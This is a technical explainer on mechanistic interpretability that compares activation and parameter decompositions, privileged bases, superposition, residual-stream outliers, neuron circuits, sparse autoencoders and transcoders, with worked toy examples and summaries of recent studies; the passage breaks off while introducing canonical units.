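# Activations or Parameters: Choosing the Basis, Layers and Units for Taking a Neural Network Apart

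## Activations, parameters, bases and layers

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out the algorithm a trained neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, which finds the numbers that make the network work, but nobody writes down what those numbers are for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering a network in three steps: break it into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses. The last two steps depend on the first, because if a part combines pieces of different mechanisms, no simple hypothesis about its role will be accurate.

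A researcher taking a neural network apart can start by breaking up its activations, the numbers it computes on an input, or its parameters, the stored numbers it uses to compute them. Either way, the researcher also has to decide how closely to follow the architecture's own division into neurons, attention heads and layers.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network can compute the absolute value of a number x using ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network multiplies x by 1 and by −1, applies ReLU to each product, multiplies each result by 1, and adds them. On the input 3 it computes (3, −3), then (3, 0), then 3. On the input −3 it computes (−3, 3), then (0, 3), then 3.

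The numbers in those brackets are *activations*, which exist only while the network processes a particular input. The four multipliers (1, −1, 1, 1) are *parameters*, or *weights*, which are the same for every input. Training usually sets the weights; a person chose these, but training could find them. The two middle activations are a point in a two-dimensional activation space. The four weights are a point in a four-dimensional *parameter space*, and that one point represents the whole network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat large networks the same way, flattening all the weight matrices into one long vector.

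*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses *neuron* to mean a single value produced by a function, such as ReLU, that acts on each number separately. The absolute-value network has two neurons.

*Ablation* means removing or shrinking a part to see whether the output changes. If a researcher multiplies the second neuron's output by zero, the network still returns 3 for the input 3, but it returns 0 for the input −3. So the second neuron matters only for negative inputs. The researcher could get the same result by changing a parameter instead, setting the weight −1 to zero.

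### A transformer block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and assigns each token a vector. Every layer then adds its result to a running vector x for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the *residual stream*. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying x by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector.

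A transformer consists of a stack of blocks, and each block makes two additions to the stream. *Attention heads* make the first. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's stream: a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into fractions that add up to 1. These fractions are the attention pattern A. The head then averages the values using those fractions, multiplies by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Summed over all heads in the block, the update for token i is

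x_i ← x_i + Σ_heads Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

where j runs over the tokens up to and including i. Heads are what move information from one token to another.

The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) makes the second addition, working on each token by itself:

x_i ← x_i + W_out g(W_in x_i)

Here g is a function such as ReLU, applied to each number separately. The MLP has the same structure as the absolute-value network but is far wider. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

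Everything written W is a parameter. The stream x, the queries, keys and values, the pattern A and the neurons are activations. (Each block also rescales the stream before reading it. Most of that operation folds into the neighbouring weights, and the formulas above leave it out.)

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its possible outputs. The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because its output is always a multiple of (2, 1), and the multiple depends only on how far the input points along (1, 2). A rank-one matrix therefore reads one direction and writes one. In the small transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021, a typical stream had 768 dimensions and a typical head had 64. The product W_O W_V is then a 768-by-768 matrix with nearly 590,000 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head moves passes through its 64-dimensional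 value vector.

### When a change of basis changes nothing

A *basis* is the set of coordinate directions used to write down a vector. If the axes turn 45 degrees clockwise, the coordinates of the arrow (1, −1) become (√2, 0), but the arrow itself stays the same. Whether a network's own axes deserve attention depends on whether the network would work just as well with different ones.

Two linear maps in a row compute y = W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, where R is a rotation, the two changes cancel, so the output is the same for every input even though the activations in the middle have changed. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such transformations, point out that R can be any invertible matrix. The third coordinate of the middle vector therefore has no meaning of its own, because an equivalent network could have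 a completely different third coordinate.

Suppose there is now a ReLU between the two maps. If the middle vector is h = (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). Suppose instead that the network rotates h by 45 degrees, applies ReLU, and rotates back. The rotation gives (√2, 0), ReLU leaves that unchanged because neither entry is negative, and the reverse rotation gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0).

This is what the absolute-value network computes on the input 1. The original adds 1 and 0 and returns 1, while the rotated version adds 1 and −1 and returns 0, and it returns 0 for every other input too.

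Some changes to a ReLU network's parameters do not change its function. Swapping the two neurons along with their weights gives the parameters (−1, 1, 1, 1), and the network still computes |x|. It also computes |x| if we double the first neuron's input weight and halve its output weight, which gives (2, −1, ½, 1). Reordering and positive rescaling preserve the function of any ReLU network, and Zhao and colleagues report that some ReLU networks have further symmetries that depend on their particular weights. Reordering and rescaling keep each neuron as a unit and change only its position in the list and its scale, which are arbitrary. Since different parameters can compute the same function, a description of the parameters describes one implementation of the function.

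Elhage and colleagues build their definition of a *privileged basis* on this contrast. A layer has a privileged basis when part of the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the basis directions special and so encourages features to line up with them. (A *feature* here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code"; there is no agreed definition.) *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) extends the idea beyond the standard axes to any set of directions that an activation function or some other function makes special.

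For a transformer, the 2021 framework sorts the activations as follows.

| Activation | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | No | Rotating it along with every matrix that touches it leaves the outputs unchanged |
| Queries, keys, values | No | Invertible changes cancel between W_Q and W_K, and between W_V and W_O |
| Attention pattern | Yes | Each axis is a token position |
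| MLP neurons | Yes | The function g acts on each one separately |

The coordinates inside an attention head, including those of its value vector, are arbitrary, and so is the order of the heads in a layer. But the architecture fixes the division into heads. Each head applies its own attention pattern, so one cannot in general mix two heads and undo the mixing afterwards.

This argument is based only on the architecture and doesn't account for the effects of training. It implies that the residual stream's axes should be no different from random directions, but in trained transformers they do differ. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this difference to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights.

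### More features than neurons

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they activate for several unrelated features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found neurons that each fire on many unrelated short phrases. A combination of these neurons, rather than any single one, identifies a phrase such as "social security". In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to represent one feature each, though they caution that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron has only one meaning.

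The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest example in *Toy Models of Superposition* stores two features, a and b, in one number, h = a − b, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only a is present, with value 1, then h = 1 and the readout is (1, 0). If only b is present, with value 1, then h = −1 and the readout is (0, 1). If both are present with value 1, then h = 0 and the readout is (0, 0), so both features are lost.

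So the scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently on 5% of inputs, both appear on one input in 400. The ReLU is essential because it removes the false −1 that would otherwise show up in the other feature's place.

Superposition works against the tendency of a privileged basis to align features with neurons, and toy models show both effects. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with five ReLU neurons on ten features of varying importance. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was present only 5 to 8% of the time, the five neurons together represented eight features, and every neuron was polysemantic. The architecture had the same privileged axes in both cases, so whether each axis had a meaning of its own depended on the statistics of the data. This is some reason to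 doubt that inspecting a large language model's architecture can settle whether its individual neurons are meaningful.

### Which space, and where to cut

The first question is whether to decompose a network's activations or its parameters. Activations are the natural choice for studying what a network represents at a given moment. Most work so far has decomposed them, recently by searching for meaningful directions that need not match any neuron. Someone who wants to know what training put into the network would more naturally decompose its parameters. Braun and colleagues favor this approach. They argue that gradient descent, the training procedure, builds a network's mechanisms by changing its parameter vector, so parameter space is a sensible place to look for them.

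The second question is whether to divide a network into neurons, heads and layers. Sharkey and colleagues ask how to carve a network "at its joints" and doubt that these are the joints, because neurons and heads are often polysemantic and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Braun and colleagues concede that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, but object that it would be needlessly long, with tangled parts.

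Because all layers add to one stream, a late layer can use the output of a much earlier layer without involving the layers in between. Multiplying the early layer's output matrix by the late layer's input matrix gives the strength of this direct connection. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting values *virtual weights*.

Their best-known finding shows why this matters for *circuit analysis*, the attempt to trace how parts of a network combine to produce a behaviour. In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, they found heads that continue repeated sequences. If "green door" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "green" again, such a head attends to the earlier "door" and makes "door" more likely as the next token. The head is in the second layer, but its attention pattern doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because it can find "door" only after a first-layer head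 has marked each token with information about the token before it. Someone who takes heads as the units counts two parts here, while someone looking for pieces of computation that are useful alone might count one mechanism spread over two layers.

Editing a model through a badly chosen unit causes side effects, as in the example of two features stored in one number, h = a − b. Suppose someone wants the network to forget feature b. Setting the activation h to zero deletes a as well, whereas changing one weight so that h = a removes b and leaves a intact. This isn't decisive evidence in favour of parameters, since one could also discard only the negative values of h. But that treats the two directions along the axis as separate units, and a researcher who began by assuming that each dimension is one unit would have no reason to try it.

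Facts in a language model may pose the same problem on a larger scale. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores "the sky is blue" using neurons scattered over many layers. They contend that a single direction in parameter space would still implement the fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that require the fact, while ablating the direction to zero would leave the output on all other inputs unchanged. Someone who had that direction could remove the fact and little else, whereas someone restricted to editing one layer would reach only some of the neurons involved. Sharkey and colleagues read existing attempts to edit single layers as a sign that the layer is too coarse a unit. Whether a trained network has such a direction for each fact is an empirical question, and the thought experiment does not provide a way to find one.

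## When a network's own coordinates are special

The easiest units to use for decomposing activations are the network's own coordinates, because nobody has to search for them. Comparing them with randomly rotated axes can test whether they are special. Rotation preserves every distance and angle between activation vectors, so a property that disappears when the axes rotate depends on the original axes.

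### How an axis can become special

As the absolute-value network showed, a rotation just before an MLP's nonlinearity changes the function, but later layers might still learn to compensate. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not compensate for the rotations, so the neurons' axes mattered to that network. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights, and it got worse as they moved to later layers.

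The *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also make certain axes special. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the axes doesn't change its path. Rotating them can change Adam's path, because Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 1). Apart from the sign, SGD moves along (3, 1), while Adam divides 3 by 3 and 1 by 1 and moves along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the first one points along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (√10, 0). Adam then moves along (1, 0) in the new coordinates, which is the direction (3, 1) in the old ones.

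### Outliers in the residual stream

The architecture favours no basis for the residual stream, so a large feature should spread across all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. With 1,280 coordinates, that is under 3%.

Large transformers did not fit this prediction. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, had reported that a few stream coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than those in any other. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers, which they defined as values above 6 or below −6.

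To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a random direction behave like samples from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A single large coordinate can raise kurtosis far above that. If 1,279 coordinates are a roughly even mix of 1 and −1 and one more is 20, the kurtosis is about 73. In the trained model, kurtosis was far above 3 in the stream's own basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

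One possible cause was LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, because it does not treat all bases alike. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that does treat them alike, and the tails of its activations were at least as heavy. Another possible cause was rounding error, since computers might add large and small numbers more accurately when they are in different coordinates. But rotating every matrix in the trained model changed its loss by less than the loss varies between random seeds.

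They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both performed as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the model with a single shared rotation, heavy tails appeared instead in the basis where the layers compute. With separate rotations, only small tails remained there. A transformer can evidently work well without special stream axes. They seem to emerge when all the layers compute in the same basis, and by elimination Adam was the most likely cause.

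Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which treats all bases alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout with SGD. They trained the SGD model to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps, so undertraining doesn't explain the difference.

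They call the result conclusive, which is nearly true for this small model. Applying it to large models is still an inference, partly because training them for 16 times as many steps would be very expensive. They also do not explain how Adam's scaling of individual weights causes features to line up with the stream's axes.

### Recurrence and meaning

Kurtosis detects coordinates of unusual size. It doesn't show whether a separately trained network would develop the same ones, or what they represent. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separate two claims that people often conflate. The first is *convergence*, that an axis recurs in independently trained systems. The second is *content*, that an axis lines up with a property people can name, such as whether a noun is singular. Either can be true without the other, since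 every network might develop the same axis for a mixture of properties that has no name, and one network might have a clean sentiment neuron that no other network has.

Brown and colleagues tested whether image classifiers converge on the same neurons. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points, reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, and measured the correlation between matched neurons. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the correlation, which stayed far from perfect. Except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than pairs with random weights. The match improved considerably in more recent architectures when both networks shared two frozen early blocks. So a network can depend on its own axes even though another training run would have produced different ones.

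However, that comparison doesn't include a rotated baseline. Two networks could match poorly overall and still match better along their own axes than along rotated ones.

### Twelve language models under rotation

De Varda and colleagues measured this difference in the residual streams of 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The models come from six families, including Mamba, which is not a transformer.

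The method compares response profiles. A coordinate of the stream has one value for each sentence (averaged over the tokens), so 627 sentences give it a profile of 627 numbers. For each unit of some target, such as another model, the researchers find the single coordinate whose profile correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They choose the match on one set of sentences and measure the correlation r on another. With i(j) as the coordinate matched to target unit j, the score is

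score = (1/n) Σ_j r(x_i(j), y_j)

where n is the number of target units, and a negative match counts as positive. Then they rotate the first model's axes gradually, from no rotation (α = 0) to a completely random one (α = 1), and repeat the matching at each step. If the axes were arbitrary, the score would stay flat.

A full random rotation lowered the average score between Pythia-160M and the other models from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and the score fell for all 12 pairs. One pair matched Pythia-160M with a second copy trained from another random seed. That pair scored higher overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about the same amount. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike without noticeably increasing the advantage of their native axes.

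The second kind of target was the human brain. Volunteers had read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. De Varda and colleagues matched voxels in language areas to single model coordinates. Rotation reduced the score by about 17% in one experiment (from 0.065 to 0.054) and about 27% in the other (from 0.071 to 0.052), and every model showed the drop in both. Because a voxel pools the activity of many thousands of nerve cells, this is only indirect evidence that individual units in brains and models correspond.

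For content, the targets were properties that people had labelled, including correct endings on made-up words, grammatical sentences, true category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects" rather than "gems"), and ratings of how strongly words evoke the senses or emotions.

| Target | Claim it tests | Native minus random | Native axes ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | Convergence | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
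| Brain responses, first experiment | Convergence | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | Convergence | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings on made-up words | Content | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | Content | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | Content | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Sensory ratings | Content | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
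| Emotional ratings | Content | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The differences are small but consistent. Some of the drop might come from the sizes of the coordinates rather than from what they respond to. Correlation ignores the scale of a native coordinate, but rotation mixes coordinates, so one with very large variance would dominate all the rotated axes and make them nearly interchangeable. De Varda and colleagues removed one source of this problem by leaving out the first token, and sometimes the last, whose enormous activations had inflated the results.

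De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score. On held-out data, the best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. The gap was large when the targets were other models or linguistic properties, and smaller for brain data. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. The best rotation can score highly on these tasks because the stream has hundreds of coordinates, enough to align a different axis with each of about two dozen properties. Since the native axes score above random and well below the best rotation, they call them "partially canonical".

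In every model, a linear predictor of these properties concentrated its weights on fewer coordinates in the native basis than in rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this might keep different computations from interfering, but did not test this.

Most of the effect comes from training. The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, in five sizes, at 29 points during training. Before training, the average advantage of native axes was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, with the largest increase after about 60 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues found that trained image classifiers match less well than random ones, but the two results are compatible because they measured the total match, not the advantage over a rotation.

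### Where theory places the special axes

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the mathematical case for convergence. It starts from the idea that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble one another. Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if the individual coordinates match, up to reordering and rescaling.

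For ordinary layered networks, Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, as long as the task uses the axes. With ReLU, an axis counts as used if its value is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer depends on it.

The proof relies on the bend in ReLU at zero. If network A applies ReLU to two coordinates, its output bends along the lines where each coordinate equals zero. Network B has axes at 45 degrees to these, so its output bends along the diagonals. A linear map can stretch or rotate B's output, but it cannot remove a bend or move it to different inputs. It can therefore turn B's output into A's only if the two networks apply ReLU along the same axes.

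The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of axes that must match:

matched share ≥ m / d

Here d is the layer's width, and m is the smallest number of axes a network of that design could use to solve the task. If a task needed at least 1,000 neurons in a layer of 3,000, at least a third of them would have to match.

A second theorem explains why networks might be weakly aligned to begin with. If two networks have no redundant units and agree at the final layer, they also agree at every earlier layer, apart from exceptional cases with zero volume in parameter space. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are free of redundancy, and whether training might favour the exceptional cases. Redundancy could explain the poor matches among wide image classifiers. If the task needs only a small fraction of the neurons, m/d is small and the theorem guarantees little. Yamins and Nayebi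 expect the ratio to be moderate or high in many trained networks, but they haven't measured it.

Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that the special axes in transformers are in the MLP and attention branches. It predicts only weak alignment in the residual stream, so two models could carry the same information there in unrelated coordinates. They use this to reinterpret Kapoor and colleagues' (2025) negative result on vision transformers, arguing that tests on stream coordinates examine the wrong part of the network.

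De Varda and colleagues looked there and found a small effect. This counts against a strict reading of the claim that such tests will miss the special axes. It doesn't contradict the theorems, which don't guarantee that stream axes match but don't prove that they must be arbitrary either. The theorems describe what the task forces on every solution, whereas Adam influences which of many equally good solutions training reaches. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues trained with rotations are consistent with this, since they performed just as well without special stream axes.

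De Varda and colleagues propose a way for the stream to acquire such axes anyway. Each entry of the MLP's output matrix W_out connects one neuron to one stream coordinate, and Adam scales the update to each entry separately. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to whatever they respond to. If those neurons recur across models, so will the coordinate. This is a hypothesis, and their experiments covered only the stream. A good test would be to train matched models with SGD. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of native axes in those models should shrink in the stream but remain among the MLP neurons.

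One way to strengthen the link between neurons and stream coordinates is to train a transformer with most of its weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. For several simple tasks, they found circuits in which neurons and individual stream coordinates often correspond to natural concepts. A rotation would replace most of the zeros with other numbers, so this training makes the stream's own axes special. However, sparser models are less capable.

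### Reading a meaning from an axis

Whether an axis has a readable meaning depends partly on the examples used to test it. Gurnee and colleagues searched for meaningful neurons with *sparse probes*, classifiers that predict a property from at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 picks out a single neuron. In a search for a politician neuron, one that responds to people in general will score well if the other examples are random words, and one that responds to political content in general will score well if they are all names of people who aren't politicians. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron represents politicians, people or political content.

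A direction can also have a clear meaning without lying along a coordinate. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the direction that a model's final matrix assigns to the token the model is about to predict. Moving the last residual stream vector along this direction raises that token's score, so the direction's meaning is known in advance. Across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda found that a narrow region around the direction groups prompts with related meanings. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the region has fewer than 20 effective dimensions. Disturbing the region's highest-variance directions changed the output immediately, while disturbing the group with the next-highest variance changed it several tokens later. But the direction Guda studied changes whenever the predicted token changes, so it can't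 replace a fixed set of axes.

### Circuits built from neurons

Correlations cannot show that a network uses a neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University tested whether a model uses its neurons by intervening on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They asked how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour of the model. They compared the model's own coordinates with directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few active units.

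The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and in harder examples a distracting noun stands between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". There were four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for choosing the units and 40 for testing them. The researchers scored every unit by its estimated effect on the output and kept those with the highest scores. They then replaced all the other units with their average activations over the dataset and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb. (A neuron that matters at two token positions counts as two units.)

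If m is the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one, the *faithfulness* of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 in the whole model, by 0 with everything replaced, and by 3.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 0.9. *Completeness* is the same fraction measured after replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

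Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had represented the network's own basis by the coordinates of the MLP's output to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons of the same MLPs, before W_out mixes them, and found that the circuits they needed were about 100 times smaller. This agrees with the theory, which places the special axes inside the MLP. It also suggests that the stream's native axes, despite their slight advantage, aren't good units for circuits, at least for this behaviour.

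With integrated gradients, the usual way of scoring units, neurons still required somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoders. The gap closed when the researchers switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the input at hand. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The approximation is used only to choose units, and the tests still run on the original model. Neurons' poor reputation in this kind of work seems to have come partly from measuring in the wrong place, with noisy scores.

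A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. To see whether neurons also have interpretable content, Arora and colleagues examined how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. Using existing, automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found the same categories in a different model, using learned units instead of neurons. This suggests that the intermediate steps recur across models, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron does.

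Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. The 23 neurons were chosen because their descriptions fit the expected explanation, which is bound to make the circuit look tidier than it is. A better test scaled one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in the dataset. On most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

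This is good evidence that some neurons have both a causal role and a readable meaning. It provides little information about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

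## Directions in activation space as units

A feature in superposition has a direction in activation space but no neuron of its own, so anyone who wants one unit per feature has to search for the directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, which produced the learned directions that Arora and colleagues compared with neurons. A *transcoder* applies the same idea to a layer's computation. Both tools produce a *dictionary* of learned units called *latents*.

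### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Take the residual stream x at one token. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write these steps in a general form. With ReLU as the activation function, they are

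f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. Latent i reads one direction (row i of W_enc) and writes another (column i of W_dec), and its activation f_i sets how much of the written direction to add. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x perfectly with one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part, which would reveal nothing. (The columns of W_dec have length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and stretch the columns to compensate.) Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest activations.

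Suppose a two-dimensional stream stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). An autoencoder with three latents can use these directions in both its encoder and its decoder. If only the first feature is present, with value 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The autoencoder has recovered the feature even though three features share two coordinates. If the first two features are both present with value 1, the latents are (½, ½, 0) and the reconstruction is half as long as x. As with the two features stored in one number, the scheme depends on features rarely occurring together.

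Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask and colleagues studied eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which 35 to 44 were active on an average token. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by having a language model summarize them.

### From latents to circuits

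A circuit also needs connections between its units. If one autoencoder sits before an MLP and another after it, a latent in the first connects to a latent in the second through all the MLP's neurons. Researchers often estimate the strength of this connection by multiplying the earlier latent's activation by the gradient of the later latent with respect to it. That gradient can change from one input to the next. In the absolute-value network, the gradient of the output with respect to x is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so a researcher who measured it only at x = 3 would wrongly conclude that raising x always raises the output.

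Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by replacing the MLP. Their transcoder has the same two steps as an autoencoder,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

but x is now the MLP's input, and the target is the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The transcoder is an MLP with far more neurons than the original, only a few of which are active at a time. For the absolute-value network, two latents would be enough, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and their weights would be the same for every input.

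This changes what a unit is. An autoencoder's latent stands for something present in the activations, while a transcoder's latent stands for a step of computation: if the stream contains this direction, add that one. When latent i in one layer feeds latent j in a later layer directly, its contribution is

contribution = z_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the direction latent i writes and e_j is the direction latent j reads. Only z_i depends on the input. If z_i is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, latent i adds 2 to the sum that determines whether latent j activates. The dot product is a virtual weight between latents, and it is the same for every text.

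Attention heads also carry information between latents. To trace this, Dunefsky and colleagues pass the signal through the head's W_O W_V matrix and multiply by the attention fraction. To build a circuit, they start from one latent, find the units that contribute most to it, repeat the search from each of those, and keep only the strongest paths. They treat the attention pattern as given, so the circuit can show what a head moved but not why it attended to that token. In the "green door" example, the circuit would therefore not explain the attention pattern that makes the mechanism work.

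### What the circuits have shown

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether these circuits are informative by interpreting latents without seeing the text that activates them. For one latent in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, they traced the circuit on a particular input back to earlier latents and identified each by the vocabulary tokens that would activate it most directly. The contributing latents responded to semicolons at the current token, and to years such as 1973, surnames, and an opening parenthesis at earlier tokens. The researchers correctly guessed that the original latent responds to semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

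They also compared latents with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. They ranked the units of one MLP by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts and kept only the top k. For k below 24, the transcoder's latents preserved more of the behaviour than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. The advantage of latents may be partly due to the ranking, because variance is a crude way to rank neurons. Arora and colleagues later found that neuron circuits for a different task shrank considerably when the neurons were ranked by better methods.

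The price in readability seems low. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders at preserving the model's predictions with a given number of active latents. (They tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.)

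Other researchers have since applied transcoders to models other than GPT-2. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents per layer to build circuits in the Qwen-3 language models. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies them to models of biological cells, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to an image generator. Learned directions give researchers units they can name, connect and test by intervention, but it is much harder to establish whether the network itself computes with these units.

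### Different dictionaries, different units

If latents were basic units, a larger dictionary should eventually stop producing new ones. The main reason to doubt this is *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents often replace one broad latent when researchers enlarge a dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

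Splitting alone might only mean that the larger dictionary has finer resolution, so Leask and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down further).

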